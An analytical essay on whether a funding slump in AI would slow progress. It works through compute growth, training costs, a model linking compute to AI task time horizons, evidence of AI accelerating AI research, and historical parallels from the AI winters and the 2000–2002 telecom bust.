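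Defenders of the build-out can point to earnings. The ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept pace with expectations. According to Yicai, analysts' profit forecasts for the next year have risen faster than share prices, so shares have become cheaper relative to expected profits. The technology analyst Dan Ives called the November fall a "panic driven sell-off" and advised against selling. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by 42 percent between its first and third fiscal quarters, from $81.6 billion to $115.8 billion.

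Nvidia's revenue is weaker evidence of demand than it appears, because it measures the spending that critics consider excessive. The shortage of computing power is stronger evidence. In October 2026 demand exceeded supply and the price of capacity was rising, whereas overbuilding should have left data centers empty and pushed prices down. But developers pay for some of that capacity with investors' money, so part of the shortage would disappear if the funding stopped. The most direct evidence of demand is the money that AI companies' own customers pay. On this measure, the finances of Anthropic, which is close to covering its operating costs, support the optimists' case much better than OpenAI's do.

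Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market. They think earnings support the largest listed suppliers better than they support speculative data centers, application companies with thin profits, and highly valued private developers. Writing in May 2026, they warned of credit-fueled bubbles if AI investment came to rely heavily on debt or circular deals. The Federal Reserve's figures suggest that it now does, so their conclusion seems somewhat too optimistic.

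Their division by type of company still fits the evidence better than a single judgment about all of AI. A data center company that has borrowed heavily to serve one unprofitable tenant could fail after a modest disappointment, while Microsoft or Alphabet could cut spending and rely on its other businesses. A slower build-out might even help the hyperscalers. Richard Saperstein, an investment manager quoted by Croucher, argued that a slowdown would free up their cash and make the boom last longer. The price of renting existing chips should give an early sign of who is right. If it falls steeply while customers' spending on AI is still growing, companies have built too much too soon.

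## From dollars to computing power to capability

If companies cut their spending on data centers, the effect on AI models will depend on how much less computing power the companies get and how much capability that power would have produced. Estimating the lost computing power is mostly arithmetic. The most useful tool for estimating the lost capability is a simple economic model from 2025, but evidence from 2026 conflicts with one of its main assumptions.

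### How fast computing power grows

Growth in computing power is the product of growth in spending and growth in price-performance, the amount of computing that one dollar buys:

compute growth = spending growth × price-performance growth

AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A developer that triples its spending in a year should therefore get 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 times as much computing power.

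OpenAI's growth in 2025 roughly fits this. Its spending on computing rose 2.8-fold that year, to $16.3 billion, so its computing power should have grown 3.7-fold. Based on the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centers, Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, slightly more than four times as many. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit for comparing others.) The two growth figures need not match exactly, because spending covers a whole year and the chip count applies to its last day.

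The next table gives current growth rates. The rates for Anthropic's spending and for chip sales come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the others come from its article on frontier labs.

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on computing | about 4 times |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | about 3 times |
| Hyperscalers' capital expenditure | about 1.7 times |
| Price-performance of AI chips | about 1.3 times |
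| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2025 | about 4 times |
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | about 3 times |
| Computing power of new chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5 times |

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The world's computing power has grown faster than the 2.2-fold rate (1.7 × 1.3) that the hyperscalers' budgets would imply. AI chips have probably taken up a growing share of those budgets. Sales of new computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, though the evidence is not statistically significant.

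Price-performance can also get worse for a while. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 because demand exceeded supply, so a developer renting at the market price got almost a quarter less computing for each dollar. If a funding slump made many developers cut back at once, rents would probably fall, and computing power would shrink by less than spending did.

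OpenAI and Anthropic can keep increasing their computing power faster than the world total only while their share of that total is small. They had about 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power keeps quadrupling every year while the world's triples, their combined share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling every year after that would require the world's AI capital expenditure to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That seems feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The growth of frontier developers' computing power is therefore likely to slow around the end of the decade, even if investors remain enthusiastic.

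### What training costs, and what else developers pay for

To estimate what a training run costs, researchers convert the number of arithmetic operations into hours of chip time and multiply by a rental price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

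Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, about 9.9 × 10^14 for the chips Denain and Wu consider. Utilization is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, usually between 15 and 35 percent in the main part of training. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, which the formula converts to 560 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilization. At $2 an hour, those would cost $1.1 billion. The extremes of both ranges give costs from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion, so such estimates are accurate only to within a factor of about two. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes, uses chips less efficiently and would raise the cost.

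The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on R&D compute, which also includes experiments, training models that are never released, and generating training data.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
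| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably make up a larger share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Denain and Wu suspected that companies behind the frontier could skip many experiments by copying what had worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

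Because final runs are a small part of the budget, the size of a developer's largest model is a poor guide to its resources. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, yet the final run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. In a funding squeeze, a developer with a flat research budget could still quadruple its largest run by raising that run's share of the budget from 10 to 40 percent and cutting everything else by a third. It would seem to outsiders to be growing as usual, but it would be running fewer of the experiments that improve its next models.

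### Two years of flat spending

If a developer that has been tripling its spending every year has to hold it constant for two years, the developer still benefits from better chips.

| Computing power (start = 1) | Spending triples each year | Spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| After two years | 15.2 | 1.7 |

After two years of flat spending, the developer has about a ninth of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If its spending then starts tripling again, it remains about 1.6 years behind its old path, because computing power takes that long to grow ninefold at the old rate.

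The example assumes that the developer rents its chips and pays for them again each year. Companies that buy chips keep them, so their computing power would grow faster on a flat budget. Chip sellers worldwide had delivered the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, including about 13.3 million that year. If buyers had then held their spending at the 2025 level, they would have bought 17.3 million in 2026 and 22.5 million in 2027. The total would have tripled to about 60 million by the end of 2027. If it had tripled every year, it would have reached 180 million. These totals don't subtract chips that wear out or that owners retire, but they show why a freeze in capital expenditure would slow the growth of computing power without stopping it.

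### A model of time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

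Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to estimate what would happen to this trend if computing power grew more slowly. It has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A × C)

If A doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half as many operations. In the second equation, algorithms improve through experiments that use an amount of computing E:

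dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ expresses how much additional experiments help, and β expresses how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A depends on E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too quickly, A^β rises faster than E^λ and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, progress speeds up. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of A therefore settles at

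growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Computing power has grown so fast that Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to be half complete within months. Both C and A then grow in proportion to computing power. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where ε is the percentage increase in the time horizon from a 1 percent increase in training compute with the same algorithms. Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant over that period. If it stays constant, growth in the time horizon remains proportional to growth in computing power.

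The growth rates here are logarithmic, so they can be measured in doublings per year. Computing power that grows fourfold a year doubles twice, so a slowdown to twofold growth, or one doubling, halves the growth rate. The doubling time for the time horizon therefore lengthens from 7 months to 14.

| Growth of R&D compute per year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months |
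| 3 times | 9 months |
| 2 times | 14 months |
| 1.3 times (flat spending, better chips) | 37 months |

In the last row, two years of flat spending would multiply the time horizon by only 1.6, compared with 11 on the old trend. The slowdown would come later than the model predicts, because the model assumes that new computing power improves AI systems immediately.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

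If ε is constant, each doubling of training compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor among models trained with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that its developer trained in nearly the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' time horizons from their scores on other tests.

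They then fitted lines with a single shared slope to all 30 data points. The fit had an R² of 0.91, where 1 means every point lies exactly on its line. The largest models did slightly worse than the lines predicted, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which is not the best use of computing power for the largest ones. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.95.

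The slope was about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 percent if algorithms stay the same. Time horizons have grown much faster than added compute could explain, and Whitfill and colleagues attribute the rest to better algorithms, which they estimate became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training compute, that is equivalent to 14 times as much computing power each year. Time horizons would then grow by a factor of 14^0.45, or about 3.3, each year, doubling every seven months. The estimate for algorithmic progress is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from 2 to 37 times a year.

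The test supports the first equation over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The second equation makes algorithmic progress depend entirely on computing power, and therefore on money. The test provides no evidence for or against it, because comparing models that share the same algorithms cannot show what makes algorithms improve. The researchers do not consider the evidence decisive.

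Equal multiples of the time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Difficulty rose steadily beyond that. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth up to 2025 may have come from this easier range. If so, forecasts that project the same growth onto longer tasks are too optimistic.

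### The forecast and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate. On these projections, OpenAI's computing power would grow at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slow. AI agents that complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. Agents that complete such tasks 80 percent of the time would be delayed by seven years.

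The delays are longer for harder milestones because AI passes the easier ones before the slowdown begins. They also depend heavily on whether ε stays constant. Results for the largest Llama and Qwen models suggest it might decline with scale, and when the researchers assumed that it does, the delay for one-week tasks at 50 percent reliability grew from two years to seven.

So far OpenAI's spending has not slowed. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The company also expects data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year.

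A slowdown may still follow. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI projects $121 billion of computing spending by 2028. If that figure is for 2028 alone, spending would grow only about 1.6-fold a year after 2026. With chips improving by 30 percent a year, computing power would grow about twofold a year, the same rate as in the slowdown in the model's 14-month example.

Time horizons, however, have grown faster than the model predicts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025. By early 2026 it had fallen to roughly three and a half months, according to *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*. METR updated its figures in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's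 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the previous version and describes some capabilities as still improving exponentially.

If fourfold growth in computing power goes with a 7-month doubling time, a 4-month doubling time would require

4^(7/4) = 11-fold growth a year.

No frontier developer is known to have sustained growth in computing power anywhere near that fast. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so something other than the amount of computing power must have sped up progress.

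Measurement error probably doesn't explain the gap. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. Fithian's finding makes the gap harder to explain, since time horizons should have grown more slowly once models were past the easy stretch.

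Part of the answer may be how developers use their computing power. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and METR's original tasks were mostly of that kind. Progress is much weaker on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

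### Does computing power limit research?

Another possible answer is that AI has started to speed up its own development, which the model rules out. The model's second equation includes computing power but no researchers, human or artificial. Whitfill and colleagues left researchers out partly for simplicity, and they say the model applies only while computing power is the main limit on progress.

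OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence that computing power is scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. If they had been short of ideas or time, many of those chips would have stood idle. OpenAI also expects computing power to become a more important limit as AI agents remove other limits.

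But research labor also matters. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the second equation, using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50, so a 7-month doubling time becomes 13 months instead of 14. The difference is small because staff grows much more slowly than the number of chips.

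AI agents could make research labor grow much faster. Before June 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organization worked fewer hours in total than its human staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. An hour of an agent's work is surely worth less on average than an hour of a researcher's. Agents do little high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. But if agents made OpenAI's effective research labor grow as fast as its computing power, the appendix's numbers imply that halving the growth of computing power alone would cut growth in the time horizon by only about a third.

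But the agents also need computing power. By August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing power a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000. A developer that ran short of money would run fewer agents as well as fewer experiments.

The falling price of AI partly makes up for this. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75 percent accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

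Better chips account for a factor of only about 1.3 in the 13-fold annual fall in the cost of using a model. The remaining factor of ten comes from better algorithms, smaller models that learn from larger ones, and perhaps lower profit margins. These figures are not estimates of A, which concerns the cost of training a model. The fall does mean that a developer with a flat budget could run far more agents of a given ability each year, and that existing capabilities would keep getting cheaper for everyone during a slump, at least for a while.

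### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests.

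METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of it. On those figures, AI assistance has raised the pace of progress by about 70 percent. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4 and AI's contribution to about 30 percent. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores indicated, in which case some of the measured acceleration did not happen. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, so the result may not extend to work that lacks them. Anthropic removed more than half of the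 evidence that METR considered most informative before publication, and outsiders cannot check how much of the conclusion depends on it.

Anthropic's stock market filing stated that the company "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, for reasons other than more computing power. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

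The speedup from adding AI agents to research may be limited. Economic models of research usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes economist Philip Trammell's objection that people or agents can divide up a project only to a point, because some steps have to wait for others. If he is right, adding millions of agents would help much less than these models imply, and computing power for experiments could become the main limit again.

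Whitfill and colleagues' model probably overstates how much progress now depends on growth in computing power. It described the years up to 2025 well, when people did nearly all the research. Since then, progress on well-defined tasks has sped up without a matching increase in computing power. But nobody has yet observed how AI-assisted research progresses when computing power stops growing, because computing power has kept growing severalfold a year at every frontier developer for which there is good data.

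### How long a funding cut takes to matter

If investors withhold money today, companies will have less computing power in later years. The Information reports that computing infrastructure can take years to finance and build. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of one gigawatt of capacity at about $38 billion, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimates as much as $50 billion. Owners therefore arrange much of the money long before a data center starts running.

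The later steps are shorter. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install chips after delivery in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the year. Because of this delay, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running, or possibly 8 million if installation took two quarters. Developers then need time for experiments, training and safety tests. Denain and Wu assume that a model appears about three months after the spending that produced it, but OpenAI took seven months to release GPT-4 after training ended.

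Anthropic's recent financing shows how these delays would protect a developer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, much as in Meta's Hyperion deal. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. Before construction began, other lenders provided $15.2 billion for five data centers to house such systems. Much of this computing power would still arrive if investors lost interest in AI now.

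Epoch AI concludes from this case that financing is unlikely to be the next limit on frontier computing power. Anthropic's yearly revenue was running below $9 billion when it announced the plan, and lenders still supplied nearly $50 billion. However, the chipmaker Broadcom had promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt. Lenders charged 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without that protection, compared with 5.75 percent on most of the rest. The analysis dates from August 2026, before the sell-off in AI shares, and later borrowers may not get such terms.

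Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that long contracts protect Anthropic's computing power only while it can pay, and that its customers can leave at any time. A modest fall in demand might help research for a while, because Anthropic could run experiments on the chips its customers no longer needed, but a large fall would leave it unable to pay for them.

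The delay also depends on which funding is lost. If a developer loses the cash it uses to rent chips by the month, it has to cut experiments almost at once. If lenders stop financing new data centers, the shortage appears only when those buildings would have opened. A halt in lending in early 2027 might therefore have little effect on the models released that year, and would probably matter most in 2028 or later. Investors might have returned by then, but the data centers not started in 2027 would still be missing.

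## What earlier funding busts did to technical progress

No frontier developer has yet gone through a long loss of funding, so the evidence about its effects has to come from earlier busts. Two of them, often called AI winters, hit AI research in the 1970s and the late 1980s. The third hit internet and telecommunications companies from 2000 to 2002. The three differ too much in who stopped paying and what the money had bought to support a general rule about how much a bust slows progress, but they do suggest which kinds of work are most fragile.

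### The cuts of the 1970s

In the 1960s, the US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any promise of specific results, according to the historian Thomas Haigh in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in *Communications of the ACM*.

Conditions on government funding for AI tightened after 1969, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council history of American government support for computing. A new head of DARPA's computing office gave AI a formal budget, which brought more scrutiny. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to the military. In 1975 a new DARPA director, George Heilmeier, began moving most of the agency's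 AI research toward military applications. He kept the AI budget level while American prices rose by about 9 percent a year, so its purchasing power fell.

In this bust, the leading American labs mostly lost research freedom rather than money. The National Research Council found that DARPA's payments to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "even diminish much". Robotics fared worse, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute, the builder of the robot Shakey.

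Britain cut AI funding more sharply. By the early 1970s its Science Research Council, which had helped pay for Edinburgh University's AI department, doubted that the field was delivering results, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, for what it called an unbiased view. Haigh thinks the council wanted grounds to stop funding one Edinburgh lab.

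Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers for his survey, which was published with several replies in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but saw little reason to fund work meant to connect the two, chiefly building robots. According to an overview that accompanies the report, the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. Large sums returned in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme, according to *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, though AI was only one part of it.

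Few people seem to have left the field as a whole. The Association for Computing Machinery's interest group for AI had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by mid-1978, while the association itself grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh concludes that the 1970s winter never happened, and that people remember one because the memoirs came from the labs hit hardest by the cuts. Membership is a loose measure, since anyone curious about AI could join, and it is weak evidence about Britain. But American research continued. Stanford researchers began MYCIN, a program that helped diagnose blood infections, in 1972 and finished it in 1980. Commercial AI products in the 1980s copied its design.

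### Expert systems and Lisp machines

These products were expert systems, programs that apply a few hundred or more rules taken from human specialists. The best known, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker DEC. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Some start-ups sold similar software, and others sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations built to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used.

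DARPA encouraged the boom with its Strategic Computing program, announced in 1983. It eventually spent just over $1 billion on the program, according to Times Higher Education's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004).

Lisp machine makers lost their market to better hardware. By 1986, researchers preferred general-purpose workstations, which also ran Lisp and cost a third or a quarter as much, according to the Good Science Project's *Strategic Computing's Machine Acquisition Program*. DARPA then bought fewer machines of any kind during a budget crisis in 1987 and 1988. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and its larger rival, Symbolics, did so in 1993.

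The problem with expert systems was upkeep. Small changes in a company's business could make their rules useless, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical employees maintaining its systems. Few other customers could afford that, especially as a shortage of specialists had raised wages, Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM. At the end of 1987, DARPA gave up its flagship project, a self-driving military vehicle.

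American government funding for AI did not collapse along with the companies. The table shows National Research Council figures in millions of dollars, including funding for Strategic Computing.

| Federal AI funding | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44 | 63 | 82 | 86 | 86 |
| Applied research | 62 | 94 | 171 | 172 | 188 |
| Total | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
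| DARPA's share of basic research | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

Funding growth nearly stopped after 1986, and DARPA cut its basic research by 18 percent in 1988, but total funding was still at its highest that year. The figures end in 1988, so they don't include any later cuts. According to Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, the computer scientist James Hendler blamed this winter partly on the American cuts of the 1970s. He thought those cuts took five to ten years to have their effect because projects that had already been approved continued. The large increases after 1984 make that explanation doubtful, though new money cannot immediately replace researchers a field failed to train.

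Senator argues in *Implications for AI Research* that busts damage research funding and research trends as well as commercial investment. The clearest damage was to AI's reputation. In 1984 the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Much of this came true. By 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the 1980s peak, and for sixteen years no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

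Researchers continued their work under other names, such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Only a few worked on neural networks, which mainstream AI had dismissed but which underlie today's models. One widely used 1983 textbook gave neural networks two sentences. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the loss of faith in the old methods made room for new ones. This benefit of a bust took about two decades to become obvious, and it also required faster computers and larger datasets.

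Many of the products survived too. In 1997 companies still used more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems. The number of AI-related American patents rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, though part of that rise came from changes in patent rules. People often stopped calling programs AI once they succeeded, a habit that gave Phillips's (1999) study of the period's start-ups its title, *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

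Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which start-ups also brought out of research labs in those years. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because customers could use the software without hiring a team of rare specialists. A general shortage of capital is therefore a poor explanation for the AI bust. Customers had tried expert systems and found that they cost too much to keep running.

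### The internet and telecom bust

The bust of 2000 to 2002 was much larger and involved mostly private money. American venture investment rose from about $21 billion in 1998 to $105 billion in 2000, then fell to $41 billion in 2001 and $22 billion in 2002, according to the industry's MoneyTree survey. The two-year drop was 79 percent, compared with 51 percent between 2021 and 2023. The Nasdaq Composite lost 78 percent of its value between March 2000 and October 2002.

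Telephone and network companies had made the largest physical investments. In the five years after a 1996 law opened American telecommunications to more competition, the industry invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed. Equipment makers helped their customers pay, and by 2000 Lucent, the largest American equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans.

Companies laid much of the fiber-optic cable because of a false statistic. Executives at the network company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 2,000-fold in three years. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, or growing eightfold in three years. Meanwhile, engineers had learned to send many colors of light through one strand, which let it carry several hundred times as much data as in the mid-1990s. As a result, supply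 grew much faster than demand, even though demand was growing quickly.

A widely quoted estimate from 2002 put the share of installed fiber in use at 2.7 percent. That figure exaggerates the waste, because most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench and getting permission, so it makes sense to lay many spare strands at once. But the prices were ruinous for the owners. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5 percent of it for $250 million, which valued the whole business at about $400 million.

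The new owners could charge low prices and still make money. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash, and the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from about 3 percent in 2000 to about 30 percent in 2005. YouTube, which started that year, and Netflix's film streaming service, which started in 2007, both needed cheap bandwidth.

The telecommunications industry lost around half a million jobs after the dot-com crash. Lucent, which owned the research center Bell Labs, shrank from about 150,000 employees in 1999 to about 35,000 in 2003, partly by spinning off divisions. The number of new computer science majors at leading North American universities fell by half between 2000 and 2007. Internet use kept growing throughout, but American venture investment did not pass its 2000 level until about 2018, even without adjusting for inflation.

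### Perez's theory

The economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from cases like this one in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identifies five technological revolutions since the 1770s, from the first mechanized factories to computers and telecommunications, and divides each into two periods. In the first, which she calls installation, investors seeking quick gains pay for far more infrastructure than anyone can yet use profitably. A crash follows, and in the second period, deployment, established businesses use the infrastructure to spread the technology throughout the economy.

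In Perez's account, financial excess is useful because cautious investors would have built less. British investors lost heavily on railways in the 1840s, but the country kept the track. But Perez does not think the good years come automatically. Governments first have to change regulations and institutions to suit the new technology, which can take a decade or more.

The main objection to Perez's theory is that it rests on only five revolutions, and she chose their dates after the fact, which lets the theory fit almost any outcome. The expected golden age did not clearly arrive after the crash of 2000, and Perez later treated the financial crisis of 2008 as the second part of the same turning point. She also started with technologies that had succeeded. Lisp machines attracted eager investors too, but almost nobody wanted them after the market for them crashed. Perez could reply that they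 were a small episode within the computer revolution, but an investor in 1985 could not have known that.

It is also unclear where AI belongs in the scheme. Perez has argued that it is a development within the computer revolution, which has already had its installation period. If so, her theory gives little reason to expect a golden age after an AI crash. The theory is more useful as a reason to ask, in any boom, whether what investors have bought will still be worth using when new owners take over.

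### Whether AI chips resemble fiber

Glass fiber stays useful for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. But an AI chip's capacity is fixed at manufacture, and each new generation makes older chips less valuable.

Companies disagree about how long the chips last. Microsoft and Alphabet spread the cost of their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI technology was changing faster. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two to three years would be more realistic and that the hyperscalers were overstating their profits.

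Experience so far favors the longer estimates. In 2025 Microsoft retired the cloud servers that used Nvidia's V100 chip, more than seven years after introducing them. Google said that year that its own seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully used. CoreWeave said that when a customer's contract for H100 chips ended, it rented them out again at 95 percent of the original price. But all of this happened while computing power was scarce, and a bust would end that scarcity.

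Heavy use also causes breakdowns. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from their memory in 54 days. That is a yearly rate of

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9 percent.

Many of those chips presumably ran again after a restart or repair, so permanent failures were rarer. If chips were lost only to breakdowns, most would still be running after five years.

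Obsolescence is the larger problem. If new chips offer 30 percent more computing per dollar each year and competition passes this on to customers, the rent for an old chip falls by 23 percent a year. A chip that earns $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year, would earn

$17,520 ÷ 1.3^5 = $4,700

a year after five years and about $1,270 after ten. By then the rent would barely cover the $1,050 or so that the chip's electricity costs, and staff and repairs would probably end its life sooner.

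Because the rent falls over time, on these assumptions a chip that sits unused for its first three years loses almost 60 percent of what it could have earned in ten, while fiber left unused for three years loses far less. If a crash left new data centers idle until demand recovered, their next owners would get much less value than the buyers of Global Crossing did.

A shortage of electricity would further shorten the time the chips stay in use. New chips also do more work per watt, so a data center that can't get a larger grid connection has reason to replace old chips that still work. In a bust, data centers would have spare power and would no longer have that reason to replace chips.

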